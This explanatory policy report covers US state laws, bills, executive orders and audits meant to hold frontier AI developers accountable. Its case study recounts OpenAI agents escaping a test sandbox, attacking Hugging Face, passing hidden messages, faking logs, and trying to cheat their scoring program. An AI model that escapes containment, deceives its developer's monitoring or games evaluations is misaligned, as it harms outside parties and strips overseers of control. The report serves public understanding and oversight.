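# Can states, courts and other bodies hold frontier AI developers accountable without federal oversight?

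## What accountability requires, and what the federal government does now

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. As of December 2026, the United States has no federal statute that imposes safety duties on these companies when they build, test or release a model. Federal agencies can still apply general laws to them, and the White House has collected voluntary commitments from some of them. State legislatures, state attorneys general, courts, auditors, foreign governments and the companies' employees and investors have taken on some of the work that a federal regulator would otherwise do.

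To hold a developer accountable, an outside body needs information about what the company did, a standard for judging that conduct, someone independent of the company to check the facts, and the power to impose a consequence, such as a fine, damages or an order to stop. These requirements depend on one another. If nobody can verify an incident report, a regulator has to rely on the company's word, and it can't fine the company for a violation it never learns about.

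A voluntary promise provides at most part of what accountability requires. Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply. The framework gives outsiders some information and a kind of standard. But the company writes that standard and can rewrite it, chooses what to publish, picks any outside evaluator and faces no penalty under the framework itself if it falls short. A promise can gain legal force when an outside body is able to enforce it. A statute can require a company to follow its own published framework, and consumer protection law may treat a broken public assurance as deception.

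### Which companies count as frontier developers

Lawmakers who want to regulate these companies, but not the far larger number that only use AI, commonly set a threshold based on computing power. A frontier developer is a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations (individual steps of arithmetic). One high-end AI chip, at roughly 10^15 operations a second, would need more than 3,000 years to perform that many. A company needs tens of thousands of these chips to do it within months.

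Computing power has a practical advantage as a legal test, because a company can measure it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. But it is only a proxy for danger, and as better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computing, a fixed threshold may come to miss models that deserve attention. The main bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the responsible official raise the threshold but not lower it.

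A second test, based on money, usually decides which frontier developers carry the heavier duties. State bills tend to set the line at $500 million in annual revenue. Utah's HB 286, which failed this year, combined that figure with the 10^26 threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Under a revenue test, a laboratory that spent billions of investors' money but sold almost nothing would stay in the lightest tier, whatever it trained. The FRONTIER Act's test combines revenue and AI spending over three years.

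Few companies meet these criteria. In the United States, the ones most often discussed are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Developers do not routinely publish how much computing a model took, so outsiders often have to estimate which companies exceed the computing threshold. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department publish a list of the large developers.

### The Hugging Face incident

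In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, during testing. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, and works through a task in many steps. Most of what outsiders know about the break-in comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and switched off the safeguards used in its public products to measure the models' full ability. One service, Artifactory, connected the sandbox to the outside. It stored software packages so that agents could install what they needed without contacting the internet directly.

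The trouble with Artifactory had begun two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent in a training run tried and failed to get internet access through it. The agent's task depended on files it could not reach. On 12 May another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Other agents added notes, turning the store into a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access.

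On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Heavy agent traffic brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an administrator-level compromise and took it offline. OpenAI tightened its controls, reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's maker, on 6 July, and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

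A day after the restart, agents were on the public internet again. They now passed messages in folder names and exploited a separate flaw that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about. Agents in several runs searched Hugging Face for material that would solve their test tasks. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential information when they processed it, and later that day agents began running their own commands on those servers. In under 13 hours, they went from a single process to administrative access across several clusters of machines. By the end of 13 July, they had executed code on 41 production workers, the processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets, and had downloaded four private code repositories.

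Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems, which staff did not at first connect with Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI informed Hugging Face that day and told the public on 21 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the incident, gives a different sequence. It alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack.

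Further facts came out in stages. In late July OpenAI added seven bullet points to its first announcement, alongside a report by Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). A conference talk and the technical report followed in August. In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The public disclosure came eight weeks after the internet access of 26 May, and no federal AI law required OpenAI to tell anyone about the warnings in between.

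OpenAI did allow an outside check by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises. METR (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026) reports, in a summary of the *Brief independent investigation*, that the agents worked out a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. The agents then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

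These findings add a good deal to OpenAI's account, but the company set the terms of the review. It defined the core period in scope as 7 to 13 July, and it could redact the result. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They had noted gaps in the material before OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts in mid-August. According to The Decoder, METR has argued that a full investigation would also examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR estimates that this could take weeks or months.

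### Executive orders, the accord and the FTC

The White House had begun to ask for early access to advanced models before the incident. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, which deals mainly with cybersecurity. It asks developers for a month of access before they release an advanced model, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step, Fortune (2026) reported. The framework for reviewing the models is voluntary, and the administration kept it confidential. In a coalition letter of 9 September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged the president to publish it. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what the reviewers look for or whether a company met their expectations.

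On 29 September the president and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* recorded. The one-page document sets out four layers of control:

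- technical and operational controls on each model, including measures to keep it from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which oversees the controls and receives the reviewers' reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Its text leaves room for later laws or regulations to adopt its measures. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord names no common auditor or testing method, and the companies will meet to develop the standards themselves, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

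Of the four parts of accountability, the accord is strongest on the independent check, because the signatories agree to let an outsider test their controls. But each company may choose its own evaluator. The reports go to the company's board, and the accord creates no public authority that could demand them or act on them. If OpenAI had been under such an arrangement in June, an auditor might have noticed the message board but would have had to tell only OpenAI.

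The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and can compel companies to produce documents. An investigation of a frontier developer could give the agency information that the accord would let the company keep private. The developer would face consequences only if the FTC then brought a case or reached a settlement. The standard would be whether its business practices were unfair or deceptive, and the FTC has no rule on how to contain a model during testing.

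### The FRONTIER Act and the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would supply such rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In the announcement from Obernolte's office, Erin Houchin, one of the bill's co-sponsors, pointed to the escape from the test environment. The bill has three tiers of duties, and each tier includes the duties of those below it.

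| Tier | Who falls in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; register; report regularly on catastrophic risk from internal use |
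| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in 36 months | Submit to ongoing assessment by a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

The yearly outside audit establishes whether a company followed its own framework. The verification organisation, which would need a licence from the Commerce Department, judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model with considerable risk could pass if its expected benefits were large.

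Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million per day. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) also describes an emergency power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could last 45 days at first, on a preliminary finding, and then 90 days on a full one. Violating such an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

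The effect that the bill's reporting duty would have had in July depends on the meaning of "loss of control" of a model, which the bill counts as a critical safety incident but does not define. A developer has 72 hours to report, starting when it has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If that period had begun on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face, the company's public announcement would have come well within the limit. If the compromise that responders found on 5 July had counted, a report would have been due by 8 July, three days before agents began to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. The report would have gone to a federal official in confidence, and someone in that office would still have had to recognize its importance.

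The bill has not become law, and its text is still changing. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced. On 19 November Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to introduce it again in January 2027. Even if the bill passed quickly, the July text would give large developers a year after enactment to publish their frameworks.

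The Congress that meets in January will be friendlier to such a bill. In the elections of 3 November, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. These majorities are still too small to pass a contested law on their own. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate, and overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 votes in the Senate and, if every member voted, 290 in the House.

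Committee chairs can issue subpoenas without any of those votes. Democrats and outside groups have already put AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents on the oversight agenda. Hearings can make facts public and help prepare for legislation, but a committee cannot fine a developer for unsafe testing or order it to change its methods.

### Who can act when Washington does not

Under the US Constitution, states keep a general power to legislate for the safety of their residents. A valid federal law can displace a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can reserve a whole field for itself, but it has not done so for AI. The main federal attempts to override state AI laws since late 2025 have been Executive Order 14365, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase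 State AI*, 2026).

A state legislature can therefore write safety duties for companies that do business in the state. A state attorney general can enforce existing laws on deception or public nuisance without waiting for an AI statute, and people who are harmed can sue for damages. Foreign governments can set conditions for access to their markets. Employees, investors and customers have information or money that a developer needs, though they cannot legislate.

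Doug Fiefia, the Republican legislator who wrote Utah's failed bill, said states moved first because Congress had not acted. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel on 1 December, he said he would prefer states to keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. For now, states are writing rules for those risks too.

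## State laws that require safety plans and incident reports

California enacted the first of these laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and its main duties took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups them with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

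SB 53 mainly regulates what developers disclose. A large developer must write and publish a plan for managing the most serious risks, follow that plan, and report certain events to the state. Developers do not need state approval to release a model, and the law sets no level of danger that would bar a release.

### The duties in SB 53

The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places some duties on every frontier developer and heavier ones on large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident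 must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion. The definition also excludes risk from information that people could already find in a similar form elsewhere.

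A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its output). It must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law lets the company choose its approach to each subject. As written, it could allow a developer that seldom hires outside assessors to comply by describing that practice.

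The company must review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state cannot veto the change, even if the new version is weaker.

A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers, this report contains little more than the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may black out trade secrets and material that bears on security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. The duty begins when a company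 makes a model available for others to use, so a model kept inside the company, like the unreleased one that took part in the Hugging Face attack, needs no report.

For such models, the law relies on confidential reports. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster-response agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. An earlier draft of the law would have made the assessments public, according to a September 2025 committee analysis from the California Assembly. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if a company has to report only the assessments it makes, and no rule says what an assessment must contain, it has a reason to make fewer or less thorough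 ones. SB 53 weakens that incentive somewhat, because a developer's published framework must explain how it assesses internal use.

All frontier developers, not only large ones, must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which may be the police or another public safety agency instead of OES. The report to OES needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public, who can use the same channel. The statute does not give OES the power to demand further documents or inspect a company's systems.

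These reports are exempt from California's public records law. OES or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. From 1 January 2027, OES must produce a yearly report that anonymizes and combines details of the incidents it has reviewed.

SB 53 also bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

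Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and are capped at $1 million each. A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a forbidden statement or departing from its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them, so they face no penalty under that clause if they fail to report. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the Assembly analysis.

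### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, which passed them in 2026. The amendments brought the act close to SB 53. It covers the same class of companies and also requires them to publish frameworks and report incidents, but the state administers these duties differently.

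| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Large frontier developers must register with the state |
| Responsible office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
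| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Registration gives New York a list of the companies that accept that they are covered. California has no such list, so its officials may have to work out which companies must report to them. New York has also given the work to a department that already supervises banks and insurers, whereas California's OES is mainly an emergency-management agency.

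New York's shorter deadline applies only to events that qualify as critical safety incidents. Arnold and Llerena found that the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which adds outside audits, define the term the same way SB 53 does. Any gap in California's definition therefore exists in all three states.

### Testing the Hugging Face incident against the definition

The gap came to light within seven months of SB 53 taking effect. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

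- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

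The provision on model weights does not apply because it requires a death or an injury, and nobody has reported either. This holds even if the agents, which took credentials and private code from Hugging Face, also reached model weights.

The provision on catastrophic harm comes closer to applying. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, so their conduct matches two of the three kinds the statute lists. But the harm was far too small. Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited, and nothing public suggests it came near $1 billion.

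SB 53 did not require the developer to report the incident as a loss of control, because that category also requires death or bodily injury. The law does not define loss of control, but most ordinary meanings would cover agents that had broken out of a closed environment and were attacking another company without their developer's knowledge. The Assembly analysis shows that the harm requirement was deliberate, since late changes to the bill narrowed certain categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. A press release on the California Senate website from Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had given "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report, so anyone who relied on it would have expected a report about the Hugging Face incident.

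Only the provision on deception requires no actual harm. Some press coverage left it out. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), for example, describes reportable incidents as those that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The case for a duty to report depends entirely on the deception provision.

Its first condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its own developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was uncertain, because the agents might simply have tried every available way to solve their task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew then whether they had hidden what they were doing. The outside investigators' report of 26 August supplied some of the missing evidence. As Mission Local recounts, the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking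 logs interferes directly with a developer's monitoring, so this condition now looks considerably easier to meet than it did in July.

Commentators disagree about the exception for evaluations. The public broadcaster KQED reports in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading. The exception covers an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, nobody had designed ExploitGym, the hacking test, to find out whether a model would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. If the exception covered every evaluation, the words "designed to elicit this behavior" would be unnecessary.

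The last condition, that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena argue that an event with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of one that kills dozens of people or costs a billion dollars. They add that almost any gain in a model's abilities raises the potential consequences of its actions, so greater hacking skill alone cannot be enough. A reasonable reply is that the condition concerns risk, and an event can reveal a large risk while doing little damage, as a near miss between two airliners does. Here the agents combined two of the routes to catastrophe that the statute lists, against a company that had no part in the test. But the statute does not specify the baseline for measuring the increase in risk, or how large an increase is material.

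A developer could therefore decide in good faith that it had nothing to report, and a regulator with the August evidence could defend the opposite conclusion. Snow gave his view 16 days before that evidence appeared, and OES does not seem to have changed its position since. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true of the law in general but does not address how its deception provision applies to falsified logs.

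A duty to report would not necessarily have given the state an early warning. If OpenAI had discovered a reportable incident on 5 July, when responders found the administrator-level compromise, its report would have been due 15 days later, on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. If the 15 days had started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with the breach, the deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. SB 53 also requires only a few sentences, which would have contained far less information than OpenAI's own technical report. Arnold and Llerena write that such a report would leave open how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether earlier incidents should have alerted the company, and what safeguards it would use when testing resumed.

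Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover incidents in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to outside organisations' systems, or one in May in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. The public knows about these events because companies chose to disclose them or reporters found them, and nobody outside the companies can say how many others there have been.

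### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53's other duties apply even when an event does not meet the definition of a critical safety incident. A large developer breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, whether or not anyone suffers harm. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it would take its findings to two safety committees under its Preparedness Framework, its published safety plan. If the framework had required stronger containment than OpenAI provided, the attorney general could seek a penalty for that failure even though the attack was not reportable.

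The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, had already made this kind of allegation in February 2026 about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI released that coding model on 5 February and treated it as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment for a model with that level of capability. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving staff or hiding its abilities. The group alleged that OpenAI released the model without the required safeguards and so broke both its framework and SB 53.

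OpenAI denied this. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model had both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company had no definitive test for such autonomy, but concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked it. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

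The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no penalty action over the release has become public. The state has therefore not publicly settled what the framework required. If it had sued, a court would have had to interpret a technical document that OpenAI wrote for its own use. A sincere belief in its own reading might have reduced OpenAI's penalty, which depends on severity, but would not clearly have been a defence. SB 53 has a good-faith exception for statements but none for failing to follow a framework.

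The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI's framework named a capability level and attached safeguards to it. If the framework had promised only "appropriate measures", the group would have had almost no basis for a complaint. SB 53 therefore gives cautious companies a reason to remove precise commitments from their frameworks, which they can do lawfully if they publish the change with a justification.

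### Companies that write their own standard

Many critics regard this as the law's central flaw. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that SB 53 binds companies to their own commitments but gives the state no systematic way to check whether they keep them. It predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint fits that prediction, since it came from a nonprofit that compared public documents. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

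Companies can also lower their own standards over time. KQED cites an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger points. SB 53 makes such a retreat public when it materially changes the company's framework, but doesn't prevent it.

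The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 by arguing that the field has no agreed measure of dangerous model behaviour. Fixed technical rules would therefore address hypothetical harms, while disclosure can produce the information needed to write better rules. Brookings sees the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into ones that the public can evaluate and the state can enforce. Without SB 53, a company that ignored its safety framework would not have broken any law written for frontier AI.

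The phrase most often used for this approach, "trust but verify", comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group prepared at Newsom's request before the legislature passed SB 53. The fullest account of how to put it into practice is *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report that Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues published through the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, on 10 November. They write that lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait leave people exposed to serious risks. In their view, SB 53 eases this dilemma by generating evidence. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so lawmakers trust them to design their own risk management and disclose the reasons for it, while public bodies verify their claims.

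Singer and colleagues identify three early decisions that will shape the California law's effect for years: which companies it should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They also conclude that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They call for a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces more capable AI. Some of the report's contributors have a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 expert group, has since joined Anthropic, and another contributor now works at OES.

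SB 53 fits the "trust" half of their description better than the "verify" half. OES can review what developers send and the attorney general can sue, but the law doesn't require inspections or outside audits. The Hugging Face incident was the first prominent test of whether the law would produce evidence. Judging by the public record, the law produced almost none, because OpenAI decided what to publish and which investigators to admit. OES may have learned something from OpenAI's confidential summaries of internal risk, but the public cannot find out whether it did.

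The disagreement is partly about timing. If SB 53 is a way to gather evidence before lawmakers set firmer standards, letting companies write their own safety plans is tolerable for a few years, provided the state collects enough information to replace those plans with something better. The narrow definition of an incident undermines that defence, because the state doesn't receive the most useful information. Critics who want binding standards and defenders who want evidence first can therefore both support wider reporting.

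The present text makes it harder to influence how detailed the frameworks become. SB 53 lets OES make rules only about recognizing federal reporting standards that are at least substantially equivalent to California's. The attorney general could argue that a very vague framework is not the "compliant document" that the penalty clause requires, but no court has tested that argument. Each year, beginning by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. Its mandate does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, so changing that definition takes new legislation.

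### Proposals to amend SB 53

The legislature did not amend SB 53 in its regular 2026 session, and the 15-day deadline for reporting four kinds of incident was still in force at the end of November. In September Newsom signed two related laws on organisations that audit AI systems, but neither law requires developers to use such auditors, according to CalMatters.

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to strengthen SB 53. According to CalMatters, he asked them to widen incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and to propose independent verification of the frameworks. OpenAI had also asked for amendments. In a passage quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach an outside party's security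 and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits that description well, but the passage does not mention a duty to report.

The governor's office released the recommendations on 18 November. Companies now write their own standards, but under the recommendations the state would set a baseline that all of them had to follow, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Outsiders would test and verify models during training and development as well as at release. The state could also order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to build its own successors.

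The four experts who advised the governor proposed broadening the duty to report incidents and shortening the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If such a rule had covered the compromise that OpenAI's responders found on 5 July, the state would have learned of it by 7 July, four days before agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

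Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted the legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December.

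## Independent audits and outside evaluators

Neither California nor New York requires a frontier developer to let an outsider check whether it follows its own safety framework. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general. The final law omitted this requirement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill on auditing. Illinois adopted an audit requirement in 2026. California passed two laws that year about the auditors themselves, and some developers voluntarily gave outsiders access or promised to.

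An audit of a frontier developer examines the company's conduct. The auditor looks for evidence that staff met a standard, such as a statute or the developer's own framework. That evidence might include test records, security logs or the minutes of the meeting that approved a release. A model evaluation examines the model itself. The evaluator gives it tasks, such as finding flaws in software, to test what it can do and whether its safeguards hold. Outside testers may choose their own methods or imitate the techniques of malicious users, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

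A company that follows a weak framework can pass an audit and still release a dangerous model, while one that skips required steps can fail an audit and release a harmless model. Before the Hugging Face incident, a tester might have discovered that the agents could break out of a sandbox. An auditor would have asked why on-call staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June, and whether OpenAI's procedures allowed that. Neither would necessarily have judged whether the framework was strict enough. The FRONTIER Act would give that job to a licensed verification organisation, but Illinois does not ask its auditors to do it.

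### Illinois's SB 315

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of the act follows California's SB 53.

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large frontier developers, defined as in SB 53, to retain an auditor every year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for the finished report, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

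The developer chooses its auditor, and no state office licenses auditors or approves the choice. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the work, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

The auditor checks compliance with the section of the act that covers safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and misleading statements. That section requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so much of the audit compares the company's conduct with its own promises. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state is in a different section, which the audit clause does not mention, though Skadden describes the audit as covering the act's obligations in general. Even if the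 audit covers only the first section, an auditor would learn something about how the company handles incidents, because each framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to them.

Developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what they publish. They can require the auditor to read these on company premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The act does not expressly give the auditor a right to question staff or test a model. A federal discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have guaranteed access to personnel.

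In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material departures and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor must also disclose its methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

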